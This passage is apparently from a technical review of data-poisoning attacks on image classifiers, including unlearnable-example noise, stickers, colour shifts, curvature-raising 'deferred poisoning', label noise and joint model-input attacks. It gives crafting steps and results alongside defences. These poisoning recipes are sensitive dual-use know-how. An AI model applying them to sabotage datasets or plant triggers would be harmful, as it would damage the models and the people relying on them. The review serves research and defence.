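*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) starts from the error-maximizing noise of Fowl and colleagues, which pushes each image towards a wrong class. Noise crafted with a standard model hardly affected adversarial training, even at a poison budget of 32/255, because it mostly contains non-robust features, which the victim learns to ignore. Noise crafted with an adversarially trained model contains features that the victim will use, and it cut robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%.

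The choice of wrong class mattered just as much. The noise worked when it moved every image of a class towards the same wrong class, such as the next one on the list. It failed when each image's wrong class was picked at random, or was the least likely or most confusing class for that image according to the crafting model.

If every photograph of a frog gets horse features, as in the poison of Fowl and colleagues, the model can learn to recognise frogs by those features. If the wrong class is instead chosen at random for each photograph, about a tenth of the photographs in every class get horse features. The added features are then almost useless for predicting the label, and the model does better to rely on the original content of the photographs.

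The final version of the attack also retrains the crafting model:

1. Start with a crafting model that has random parameters.
2. Run 60 steps of PGD on each training image, moving it towards its assigned wrong class.
3. Train the crafting model adversarially for 30 steps on the altered images, with the wrong classes as their labels.
4. Repeat until the model puts at least 99% of the altered images in their assigned wrong classes, usually within five rounds.
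5. Release the images with their correct labels.

Retraining brought robust accuracy down from 31.4% to 0.6%, but it also undermines the explanation in terms of wrong-class features. This crafting model never sees a horse labelled "horse", so it can't supply horse features in the original sense. Write π for the fixed rule that assigns the wrong classes. Because π only renames the classes, reordering the model's outputs to match gives a model θ_π with

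$$L(\theta,\, x+p,\, \pi(y)) = L(\theta_\pi,\, x+p,\, y).$$

A model with random parameters is as likely to start at θ as at θ_π, so the attack should produce the same kind of noise with the correct labels. The final version is therefore best understood as error-minimizing noise made with an adversarially trained crafting model, much like the noise in *Stable Unlearnable Example*. The reported errors also fit this reading better. Under the wrong-class account, the victim should mistake class 1 for class 10 when the attacker moves class 10 towards class 1. Wang, Wang and Wang found that the victim mistook class 10 for class 1 instead, at least on test images that they had also attacked.

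Whatever the reason, the damage was severe. With a poison budget of 32/255, training on the poisoned images had these effects on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy is against twenty-step PGD:

| Training budget | Natural accuracy, clean data | Natural accuracy, poisoned data | Robust accuracy, clean data | Robust accuracy, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62% | 18.05% | 29.26% | 0% |
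| 4/255 | 90.17% | 22.16% | 41.05% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 56.52% | 51.71% | 0.57% |
| 16/255 | 67.94% | 67.36% | 52.54% | 44.25% |
| 32/255 | 34.50% | 32.53% | 29.38% | 27.83% |

At the usual training budget of 8/255, the model classified over 95% of its attacked training images correctly, so the training scores showed no sign of a problem.

A poison budget of 32/255 is very large, since it lets a colour value of 120 become anything from 88 to 152. Wang, Wang and Wang defend this budget by saying that earlier work also used large budgets against adversarial training, and they print examples to show that people can still recognise the objects. This answers the objection that the labels are no longer correct, but it doesn't show that a person would fail to notice the tampering, which is a stricter test. The large budget also accounts for much of the damage to robustness, since ordinary error-minimizing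 noise reduced robust accuracy to 13.34% in the same comparison. Because the poison budget is four times the training budget, the result doesn't contradict the containment argument. With a training budget of 16/255, half the poison budget, the loss of natural accuracy almost disappears.

The damage would often be smaller in practice, for two other reasons. Wang, Wang and Wang scored the models after the last epoch, so early stopping might have saved some of the accuracy. When they left 20% of the training images clean, natural accuracy recovered to 80.57% and robust accuracy to 37.92%, both higher than training on the clean images alone would have given.

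### Damage at equal budgets

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, used a poison that lowered the natural accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 points, with the training and poison budgets both at 8/255. The drop was about seven times as large as with earlier poisons. Researchers had generally agreed by then that a poison could hardly harm adversarial training if the training budget was at least as large as the poison budget.

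Their method makes images of different classes resemble one another inside the network, which they call entangling the features. The code that Wen and colleagues released shows the steps. The attacker trains a crafting model adversarially with a budget of 4/255 and records its internal representation g(x) of every training image. The attacker then averages these within each class to get a centre μ_y. As *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) explains, there are two ways to choose the noise. One pushes each image away from the centre of its own class, and the other pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class y′:

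$$\text{push: } \max_{\|p\| \le \epsilon_{\text{poison}}} \|g(x+p)-\mu_y\|, \qquad \text{pull: } \min_{\|p\| \le \epsilon_{\text{poison}}} \|g(x+p)-\mu_{y'}\|.$$

Adversarial training with the same budget as the poison could undo the noise, but it looks for the worst change to each image. If the poison has already moved a photograph of a cat towards the dogs, the worst change will often move it further in that direction. The model may then have to learn from images up to 16/255 away from the originals, as if the developer had doubled the training budget, which lowers accuracy even when the training data is clean. This probably explains much of the attack's effect. The stability attack works in the opposite way, like a cut in the training budget.

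The containment argument still holds here, but when the classes overlap, the worst-case loss on the poisoned images stays high, so the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful.

Wen and colleagues equate the damage with throwing away 83% of the training data. Tao and colleagues' experiments with small clean subsets agree closely. They imply an accuracy of roughly 69% for a model trained on 17% of CIFAR-10, about 13 points below their score for the full set. The poison therefore destroys most of the data's value. But a model with nearly 70% accuracy is still far from useless, and the older designs do much more harm when the poison budget is twice the training budget.

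### Stickers instead of noise

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget lets every colour value change a little. In the untargeted attack by Zhang and colleagues, the poisoner changes a few pixels by any amount. They put a small square in the upper left of each training image, covering 3% of it, or about 30 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph. A sticker can turn a black pixel white, and a training budget of 8/255 can't come close to reversing that. (Wang, Wang and Wang had already found that their noise worked when confined to part of the image. On a 16-by-16 square it left robust accuracy at 0.76%.)

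The crafting is ordinary error minimization. The attacker alternates between adjusting the stickers to lower the loss and training the crafting model on the images with stickers. It involves no adversarial training, so it took half an hour on CIFAR-10, while robust error-minimizing noise took 32.4 hours on the same hardware. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on a ResNet-18, with a poison budget of 8/255 for the noise. Each cell gives natural accuracy and then robust accuracy, with the test budget equal to the training budget:

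| Dataset and training budget | Clean data | Robust error-minimizing noise | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 88.78% / 67.22% | 51.42% / 31.93% | 70.30% / 50.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.45% / 50.47% | 83.68% / 37.92% | 63.69% / 38.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 72.26% / 40.03% | 74.08% / 36.97% | 66.02% / 36.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 62.01% / 32.68% | 63.58% / 31.82% | 60.40% / 32.04% |
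| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 64.43% / 39.20% | 40.68% / 22.30% | 39.69% / 25.93% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 56.36% / 27.95% | 56.74% / 26.55% | 51.11% / 25.82% |

On CIFAR-10, the noise does more damage at a training budget of 4/255. At 8/255 and above, it slightly raises natural accuracy, while the stickers still lower it. The stickers' effect shrinks at larger budgets, partly because adversarial training on clean data also does poorly at those budgets.

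These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, the saved version of the model with the highest test accuracy. When the training data was poisoned, accuracy often collapsed late in training. Early stopping would prevent this, so comparing final models would have made both attacks look stronger than they are. Using the best checkpoint is fair to the defence, and perhaps generous, because Zhang and colleagues recorded the best natural and robust accuracy separately, and one model may not have achieved both. A real developer would also need clean validation images to find the best checkpoint.

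The stickers' main weakness is that they are visible. A developer who notices a square in the same place on every image can paint over it or crop it out without changing the training method.

### Closing the gap between the budgets

For several years, designs that destroyed accuracy needed a poison budget about twice the training budget, and the only design built for equal budgets did moderate damage. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) narrowed that gap in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. They first looked for what successful poisons have in common, and found that they tend to reduce the mutual information between a network's internal representations of a clean image and of its poisoned version. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Across the poisons they compared, larger reductions tended to accompany larger losses in test accuracy, with a rank correlation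 of 0.78.

Mutual information is hard to estimate and harder to minimize directly, so they looked for a substitute. By definition,

$$I(Z; Z') = H(Z') - H(Z' \mid Z),$$

where H is entropy, a measure of spread. If the poisoned images of a class form a roughly Gaussian cloud with covariance Σ, the entropy of the cloud is a constant plus ½ log det Σ. Tighter clouds therefore have lower entropy. Zhu and colleagues treat the conditional entropy H(Z′ | Z) as fixed once the attacker has settled on a way to craft the noise and train the model. That step is doubtful, since tightening the clouds would normally lower this term as well. The theory is better read as a motivation for the method than as a proof that it works.

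The attacker adjusts the noise so that the crafting model's representations of poisoned images point in nearly the same direction within a class and in different directions between classes, while the crafting model keeps training on those images. The whole process takes about 3.6 hours on CIFAR-10.

Zhu and colleagues compared poisons across training budgets, all with a poison budget of 8/255. These are natural accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

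| Poison | Standard training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Ordinary error-minimizing noise | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| Stable error-minimizing noise | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| Entangled features | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
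| Mutual-information noise | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

The robust and stable kinds of error-minimizing noise stop working when the training budget reaches somewhere between 4/255 and 6/255, which is still smaller than the poison budget. Mutual-information noise keeps much of its effect at 6/255. When the training and poison budgets are equal, it lowers natural accuracy by 14.5 points, more than entangled features do in the same test.

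Zhu and colleagues report that entangled features lower accuracy by 10.6 points at a training budget of 2/255, 11.8 at 4/255 and 9.4 at 8/255. These figures don't quite support their description of the poison as ineffective against small training budgets. It does look weak beside the other poisons at small budgets, but its effect hardly depends on the ratio between the budgets. This fits the idea that it works by making the training problem harder. The other poisons give the model a false cue, and they weaken when the search can erase that cue.

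### Shifting the colours

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines small noise with a change to the colour balance of the whole image. The attacker picks three numbers for each class and adds them to the red, green and blue values of every pixel in every image of that class. This colour shift has its own limits, based on how different the image may look, and does not count towards the 8/255 budget for the noise. The attacker computes the noise and the colour shift separately, choosing each to push the predictions of a group of five crafting models towards a fixed wrong class.

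The colour shift causes most of the accuracy loss under adversarial training. On a ResNet-18, small noise from the five models left natural accuracy at 77.50%, the colour shift alone left it at 28.96%, and both together left it at 24.41%. PGD can cancel a uniform shift only up to the training budget, so a larger shift stays in the data as a reliable cue.

Dual-branch noise gave the lowest accuracy under adversarial training on CIFAR-10, 24.96%, in a comparison with twelve other poisons. Stable error-minimizing noise came second with 32.43%. Zhu and colleagues found that the stable noise has no effect at 6/255 and above, so the training budget in this comparison was probably well below 8/255. The comparison also left out entangled features and mutual-information noise. The result shows that a colour shift can still reduce accuracy under adversarial training, but it doesn't show how the shift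 would compare with the best alternatives at the usual budget.

### Compression, augmentation and purification

A developer who only wants accuracy on ordinary images doesn't need adversarial training, and may be able to remove the poison by altering the images before training. The simplest way is to save them as low-quality JPEG files, since JPEG compression discards fine detail, including most small noise. Zhu and colleagues compressed poisoned CIFAR-10 images and then used standard training. Accuracy recovered to more than 80% for every poison they tested, including their own, where it rose from 9.95% to 81.35%.

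Compression also removes detail that the model could have used. At a JPEG quality setting of 20, a model trained on clean images scored 86.57%, about eight points less than without compression. A model trained on images with mutual-information noise scored 85.26%. That is about as accurate as adversarial training on clean data with a budget of 8/255, and training on compressed images is much faster.

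Common data augmentation, such as hiding part of each image or blending two images, did almost nothing to restore accuracy, which stayed below 28% for all the poisons that Zhu and colleagues tried. Stronger augmentation, which searches for transformations that raise the loss, raised accuracy to 91.41% with ordinary error-minimizing noise but only to 67.14% with mutual-information noise.

Purification uses a generative model to redraw each image without the poison. Many versions use a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy images into clean ones. The best purification method in Zhu and colleagues' tests restored accuracy to 86.18% when the poison was mutual-information noise, compared with 89.15% when they applied it to clean images.

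The colour shift is meant to survive these defences. JPEG compression preserves an image's average colour, and a diffusion model is unlikely to correct a slightly warm photograph. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, compression raised accuracy on dual-branch noise from 13.26% to 28.88%, and purification raised it to 57.49%. A developer who suspects a colour shift can also rescale each image's colour channels before compressing it, which removes most of a uniform shift. This raised accuracy to 67.97% in the same tests.

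None of these defences makes a model robust to adversarial examples. A developer who wants robustness can clean the images before training adversarially. Fu and colleagues tried this by applying simple blurring filters to images poisoned with robust error-minimizing noise. With a poison budget of 16/255 and a training budget of 8/255, blurring raised natural accuracy from 36.37% to between 62% and 69%, depending on the filter. On clean data, the same filters lowered natural accuracy from 84.79% to between 75% and 78%. At a training budget of 4/255, blurring the poisoned images helped much less, and accuracy stayed at or below about 40%.

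### Poison as protection for data owners

Many of these researchers present their poisons as a way to protect data. In their account, the owner alters the images, the "victim" is a company that collects them without permission, and a defence against the poison is a way to get around the owner's wishes. A drop in the model's accuracy can then mean that the protection worked.

For someone trying to protect their photographs from face recognition, low natural accuracy matters most, and it may need to be very low. A model that is accurate but fragile might satisfy a saboteur, but a company could still use it to recognise faces. When Wang, Wang and Wang tested their noise on photographs of ten people, accuracy under adversarial training fell from 81.34% to 40.82%. The model still picked the right person about four times as often as guessing would.

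Owners also rarely control the whole dataset. If a company mixes their images with clean ones from elsewhere, the model's overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the protection worked. Fowl and colleagues' stricter test is more informative: the protection passes if adding the poisoned images gives no better accuracy than training on the clean ones alone. Fu and colleagues' noise passed this test at a training budget of 2/255 but failed it at 4/255, although it had looked very strong when it covered every image.

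Zhang and colleagues count a smaller loss of accuracy as success, arguing that even a small loss will discourage people from collecting the data and that a visible sticker also tells them the owner objects. By this standard, robust error-minimizing noise is counterproductive at equal budgets, since it raises natural accuracy. But a company may not notice a loss of half a point, let alone stop collecting the data, and a visible sticker is easier to remove than invisible noise.

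Owners can't change their images once they have released them, as Fu and colleagues note, while a company can keep its copies and wait for a better defence. Owners should therefore judge a poison by its result against the best available defence, since an average over several defences can be misleading. Dual-branch noise holds accuracy to 23.29% on average across seven defences and no defence at all, but the company can use the method that gets 67.97%. Zhu and colleagues report a worst case of 86.18% for their own noise, which is lower than for any other poison in their comparison but would hardly deter a company.

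Someone could use the same techniques to ruin a public dataset. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that dataset maintainers record where images come from and check that nobody has altered them.

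## Can ordinarily trained models be made more fragile without failing validation?

Most developers use standard training, which produces models with almost no adversarial robustness at the usual test budget, so detecting further damage requires a more sensitive measure. Researchers can use a much smaller test budget, such as 1/255, or measure the smallest change that causes an error. They can also add random noise to the test images. Robustness to such noise matters even to developers who don't expect an attack.

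### Fragility that accuracy doesn't reveal

A linear classifier shows how a model can become more fragile without losing any accuracy. It labels an image x by the sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights. Suppose there is a direction u, of length 1, in which natural images don't vary at all, so that u·x = 0 for every one of them. In pictures of handwritten digits, u could be a corner pixel that is always black. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, replace w with

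$$w' = w + k\,u.$$

The new classifier gives the same output on every natural image, because the added term is zero on all of them. But the distance from an image to the decision boundary is |w·x| / ‖w′‖, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. A tiny change along u can then flip the label.

Real images vary in every direction, but very little in some. Tanay and colleagues used these low-variance directions to edit the first layer of a network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The edit left accuracy at 92.0% but reduced the median ℓ2 size of the change needed to fool the network from 1.5 to 0.067.

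That attacker edits the weights directly. Tanay and colleagues also got a similar effect through the training data, by adding a faint signal to some CIFAR-10 images and labelling them all as one target class. With half the data altered, accuracy on clean images was 94.9%, compared with 95.2% for a model trained on unaltered data. The signal still worked when they altered only 0.1% of the data, but much less well at 0.01%. This is a backdoor with an invisible trigger, since the attacker chooses the signal in advance, and it requires mislabelled images.

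### Raising the curvature of the loss

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, wanted a clean-label poison that makes a model fragile in general, without a trigger. Their attacker can alter the whole training set but doesn't know the victim's architecture. The attack is meant to keep the loss low at each image while making it rise steeply nearby.

For a small change h to an image, the loss changes by about

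$$\nabla_x L \cdot h + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h^{\top} H h,$$

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the colour values. On an image that the model has learned well, the gradient is close to zero, so the second term matters most. In a direction with curvature σ, a change of size r raises the loss by about σr²/2. Quadrupling the curvature therefore halves the change an attacker needs.

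The attack measures total curvature by Q = tr(HᵀH), the sum of the squares of all the entries in H. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\;\|p\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{poison}}}\ L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, x+p, y) - Q(\theta, x+p, y).$$

The attacker alternates between two steps:

1. Train the crafting model to lower the loss on both the clean and the poisoned images.
2. Freeze it, and adjust the poison p to lower the loss on the poisoned images while raising Q.

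For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, so computing it takes about eight seconds. He and colleagues instead pick a direction v of length 1 and maximize ‖Hv‖², which takes about 0.008 seconds to compute without building H. They call this a tight lower bound on Q, but for a random v it averages only Q/3,072. It is still reasonable to maximize, because that average is a fixed fraction of Q. In their tests, the shortcut did nearly as much damage as the exact method, and poisoning all of CIFAR-10 took about four hours.

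The theory doesn't guarantee that the victim's model will be sharply curved around the images it trains on. Only the second step involves curvature, and that step changes the images, not the model. The victim then trains on those images to lower the loss. The evidence that the attack works therefore has to come from experiments.

Curvature also has more than one source. In networks like the ones He and colleagues tested, the class scores are piecewise linear in the input, so the curvature of the loss comes from converting scores into probabilities. If J contains the rates at which the scores change with the input, and q the predicted probabilities, then

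$$H = J^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(q) - q q^{\top}\right) J.$$

This is near zero when the model is almost certain of its answer. The poison can therefore raise Q by making the scores steeper or by making the model less certain. The loss term discourages uncertainty but doesn't prevent it, which may be one reason the attack also lowers accuracy.

### What the poison does to robustness

He and colleagues score robustness by the average smallest change that fools the model, relative to the size of the image:

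$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{\|r(x)\|}{\|x\|}.$$

Here D is the validation set and r(x) is the smallest successful change that a given attack finds. They use PGD, with sizes measured in ℓ∞, and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary in ℓ2. A lower score means a more fragile model. They crafted the poison on a VGG16 that had already been trained on ImageNet, with a poison budget of 3/255, and then trained several other networks on the poisoned images. Each cell gives the figure for clean training data and then for poisoned data:

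| Dataset and network | Natural accuracy | Smallest change, PGD | Smallest change, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% / 75% | 0.94% / 0.50% | 1.19% / 0.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% / 76% | 1.01% / 0.57% | 1.24% / 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 78% / 73% | 1.48% / 0.62% | 1.21% / 0.45% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95% / 88% | 1.98% / 0.93% | 5.39% / 1.10% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94% / 89% | 1.73% / 1.03% | 2.57% / 1.24% |
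| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 92% / 88% | 1.59% / 0.97% | 2.48% / 1.16% |
| Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 74% / 73% | 0.48% / 0.42% | 0.24% / 0.08% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72% / 72% | 0.50% / 0.42% | 0.28% / 0.09% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 73% / 72% | 0.49% / 0.43% | 0.23% / 0.07% |

Every model became more fragile, including those with architectures the attacker hadn't used. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the PGD scores correspond to about 2.4 steps out of 255 with clean data and 1.3 with poisoned data, if the brightest value in each image is near the maximum.

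The version that He and colleagues published at AAAI 2026 also reports accuracy under PGD with a test budget of 1/255. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the clean VGG16's accuracy from 89% to 71% and the poisoned one's from 75% to 21%. The poisoned model lost 54 points and the clean one lost 18, so the poisoned model's lower starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

Poisons that don't target curvature can also make models more fragile. Ordinary error-minimizing noise had little effect at a poison budget of 3/255, but at 5/255 it left VGG16 with 83% natural accuracy and 54% under the same attack. A larger budget didn't reliably strengthen the curvature attack. Increasing it from 3/255 to 8/255 lowered VGG16's natural accuracy from 75% to 67%, but raised its accuracy under PGD from 21% to 28%.

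The poisoned models also lost more accuracy than the clean ones under random noise. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 30 to 36 points for the three poisoned CIFAR-10 networks and by 9 to 21 points for the clean ones. The difference was smaller for Poisson noise, which imitates low-light photographs. It lowered accuracy by 23 to 28 points for the poisoned networks and by 17 or 18 points for the clean ones. He and colleagues warn that fog, rain or changing light could cause errors in a car that uses a poisoned model, but they tested only artificial noise.

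### Would validation look normal?

Poisoned models are 4 to 7 points less accurate than clean ones on SVHN and 5 to 14 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the difference is at most one point. He and colleagues write that the clean and poisoned models have almost the same accuracy, but this is true only on Tiny ImageNet. Their example is a ResNet-18 trained on that dataset, which scores 72% with or without poisoning. The published version repeats both the claim and the figures.

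The accuracy loss may come from a mismatch between crafting and training. The crafting model trains on both clean and poisoned images, which keeps it accurate on clean ones, but when all the data is poisoned, the victim model trains only on poisoned ones.

As with stability attacks, a developer would notice the drop only if they knew what score to expect. On CIFAR-10, both the poisoned score of 76% and the clean score of 81% would look wrong, since other researchers get about 94% from a ResNet-18. The clean models were therefore poorly trained, and a better training recipe might strengthen or weaken the poison's effect.

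The case for stealth is better when the attacker poisons only part of the data. A table that appears only in the 2024 preprint gives results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10:

| Share of data poisoned | Natural accuracy | Smallest change, PGD | Smallest change, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 0.94% | 1.19% |
| 20% | 88% | 0.97% | 1.03% |
| 40% | 87% | 0.71% | 0.73% |
| 60% | 86% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 80% | 83% | 0.63% | 0.56% |
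| 100% | 75% | 0.50% | 0.32% |

Poisoning 60% of the data lowers accuracy by only three points, a drop few developers would investigate, but nearly halves the smallest change that DeepFool finds. With 20% poisoned, however, the PGD score is slightly better than with clean data, so the attack seems to need between 20% and 40% of the training set, far more than an outsider is likely to control.

At these shares of altered data, deferred poisoning also looks less distinctive. He and colleagues compared it with several backdoors, including a clean-label backdoor that left VGG16 with 85% accuracy, a PGD score of 0.76% and a DeepFool score of 0.74%. Deferred poisoning had similar results with 40% of the data altered. These figures seem to contradict their conclusion that backdoors don't make models more vulnerable. Some of the added fragility may therefore be a common side effect of training on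 tampered images.

Others had pursued the goal of deferred poisoning before He and colleagues presented it as a new kind of threat. Zhao and colleagues list a 2022 attack that uses nested optimization to lower robustness while keeping accuracy on clean examples, and a 2024 attack with a similar aim.

### Wrong labels

Ordinary labeling mistakes in the training data can also make models fragile. Large networks can fit every label in a training set, including the wrong ones, and still do well on test data, which researchers call benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves that this overfitting can leave a model vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

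Suppose the data falls into N small balls of radius ρ, each containing inputs of only one class. Together the balls hold a share c₁ of the data, and each holds at least c₂/N. A fraction η of the training labels, chosen at random, is wrong. The proof goes like this:

1. A given training example is a mislabelled one from a particular ball with probability at least ηc₂/N.
2. The chance that m training examples include no such example is at most exp(−mηc₂/N).
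3. Adding this up over all N balls, the chance that any ball lacks a mislabelled example is at most δ, provided that

$$m \ge \frac{N}{\eta c_2}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

4. Any test input in a ball is within 2ρ of the mislabelled example there. A model that fits all its training labels gives the wrong answer at that point, so an attacker can move the input there.

The model then fails on at least a share c₁ of inputs at a test budget of 2ρ. For example, if ten equally common balls cover all the data, 1% of labels are wrong and δ = 1%, then about 6,900 training examples are enough, of which about 69 are mislabelled. Natural accuracy can stay close to 100%, because the model may misclassify only those 69 points.

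*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves a general theorem without the assumptions about the balls, which real images don't satisfy, but the theorem can need an enormous amount of data. For handwritten digits with a test budget of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it needs more than 10^784 examples, whereas the effect appears in practice with 50,000. They also show that no general theorem could do much better, because for some kinds of data a model can fit exponentially many noisy examples and stay robust. Real networks are more fragile than the theorem implies, probably because a network that fits a mislabelled image tends to change its answer for a whole region around that image.

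Experiments support this. Sanyal and colleagues randomly labelled part of the MNIST handwritten digit dataset and found that as the share of random labels grew, error under attack rose much faster than error on unattacked inputs. In a simpler test with two digits, the adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation. Paleka and Sanyal cite a CIFAR-10 network trained with 10% label noise that failed on about 80% of inputs when attacked with a perturbation budget of 0.004, or roughly 1/255. He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, trained on clean data, failed on 29% to 37% at 1/255, though the architectures and training differ.

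*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows in a related theoretical result that overfitting noise makes the loss under attack grow very large, even though the true function is robust.

Sanyal and colleagues warn that an attacker could insert wrong labels on purpose, but choosing them carefully may help less than expected. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random errors do at least half as much damage as the worst possible ones, if the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor and the perturbation budget at test time is twice as large. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. It was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, whereas random errors at the same rate did more harm. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others nearby.

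This kind of poison is easier to find than deferred poisoning, since anyone who looks through the images can spot a truck labeled as a frog. It may also lower validation accuracy, which looks normal only if the validation labels are correct. If the developer holds back some of the same data for validation and 10% of its labels are wrong, even a perfect model will score only about 90%.

### Does adversarial training undo the damage?

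Adversarial training helps against wrong labels because a model can't easily give one answer at a mislabelled image and another everywhere around it. Sanyal and colleagues trained models on MNIST with random labels on 15% of the images. Standard training fitted every label. Adversarial training left 997 training examples misclassified, 994 of which had random labels.

They describe this as ignoring label noise, but 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 9,000. Even allowing for random labels that happened to be right, the adversarially trained model must have fitted thousands of wrong ones. The protection is therefore only partial, and adversarial training also tends not to fit unusual images with correct labels. Stopping standard training early takes less computation and can also reduce the fitting of wrong labels, because networks take longer to fit mislabelled examples than correct ones.

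For deferred poisoning, He and colleagues report that adversarial training recovers only some of the lost robustness. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training data and method | Natural accuracy | Smallest change, PGD | Smallest change, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, standard training | 81% | 1.01% | 1.24% |
| Poisoned, standard training | 76% | 0.57% | 0.39% |
| Poisoned, adversarial training | 79% | 0.78% | 0.79% |
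| Poisoned, TRADES | 78% | 0.82% | 0.85% |
| Poisoned, curvature penalty | 71% | 1.31% | 1.54% |

The adversarially trained model is less robust here than a standard model trained on clean data, which is hard to believe if it was trained with the usual perturbation budget. A typical adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model withstands changes of 8/255, or 3.1% of the colour range, on about half of all test images. The smallest change that makes it misclassify an image must therefore average at least about 1.6%, twice the figure in the table. Even the models that Tao et al. poisoned with a stability attack were more robust than the one here. He et al. don't state their perturbation budget for training, and it was probably very small. They also don't give results for adversarial training on clean data, which would show how much of the shortfall comes from the poison.

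Theory also supports the defence. With a poison budget of 3/255 and a test budget of 1/255, the bound from Tao and colleagues requires a training budget of only 4/255, half the usual 8/255. The bound alone doesn't guarantee robustness, but there is little reason to expect this poison to remain effective against training at 8/255.

The curvature penalty in the last row is He and colleagues' own defence, which trains the model to keep Q low. It made ResNet-18 more robust than standard training on clean data but lowered accuracy by a further five points. On VGG16 it improved both, raising accuracy from 75% to 80% and the DeepFool score from 0.32% to 1.52%. Sharpness-aware minimization, a popular training method, left VGG16's DeepFool score at 0.30%. It flattens the loss with respect to the model's parameters, whereas this attack affects how the loss changes with the image.

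## How do poisoning and adversarial examples strengthen or weaken each other?

An attacker who can tamper with both a model and its later inputs can plan the two changes together, so that small changes to both achieve what would otherwise take a large change to one. Adversarial training protects against altered inputs but may make a model learn planted triggers more easily, though researchers disagree about when that happens.

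### Changing the model and the input together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, study an attacker who publishes a ready-made model for others to use and later submits inputs to it. The attacker wants one particular input x₀ to get a wrong label t, and can change the input, the model's parameters θ, or both:

$$\min_{\theta,\,x}\ L(\theta, x, t) + \lambda\,\|x - x_0\| + \nu\,D(\theta)$$

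D(θ) is the share of other inputs that the altered model classifies differently from the original. The weight λ penalizes changes to the input, and ν penalizes mistakes on other inputs. If λ is very large, the input stays unchanged and the attack is ordinary targeted poisoning. If ν is very large, the model stays unchanged and the attack is an ordinary adversarial example.

The attacker alternates between two steps, usually for fewer than 20 rounds:

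1. Hold the model fixed, and use PGD to move the input towards the wrong label.
2. Hold the input fixed, and retrain the model on the original training data mixed with copies of the altered input, labelled t.

Pang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, photographs of skin lesions and photographs of traffic signs. On each dataset they attacked 1,000 random test images, trying to make the model give each one a randomly chosen wrong label. An attack counted as successful only if the model's confidence in that label passed a threshold, such as 0.9.

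"A Tale of Evil Twins: Adversarial Inputs versus Poisoned Models" describes two "mutual reinforcement" effects. One is the leverage effect, in which the attacker accepts a little more change to the input or damage to other inputs and greatly reduces the other, while the model stays equally confident in its misclassification. On traffic signs, changing the input by 5% of what a pure adversarial example needs cut the damage to other inputs by about half, compared with pure poisoning. On CIFAR-10, accepting a tenth of the damage that pure poisoning does cut the necessary change to the input by 37%.

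These savings are relative, and some are tiny in absolute terms. Pure poisoning lowered accuracy on other images by only 0.27 points on traffic signs and 0.12 points on CIFAR-10, so halving the damage hardly makes the attack harder to notice. The damage was larger on skin lesions (1.62 points) and ImageNet (3.83 points), so there was more to reduce. On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, an attacker would probably benefit more from the reverse trade, using an almost undetectable change to the model to allow a smaller change to the input.

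In the amplification effect, poisoning and an adversarial example together produce more confidence in the wrong label than either can alone. On skin lesions, an adversarial example with a fifth of the full change gave the wrong label a confidence of about 0.25, and poisoning with a fifth of the full damage gave about 0.4. The joint attack gave more than 0.8 within the same two limits. This compares the joint attack with each attack alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from planning them together and how much from using both.

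### Why a small change saves so much

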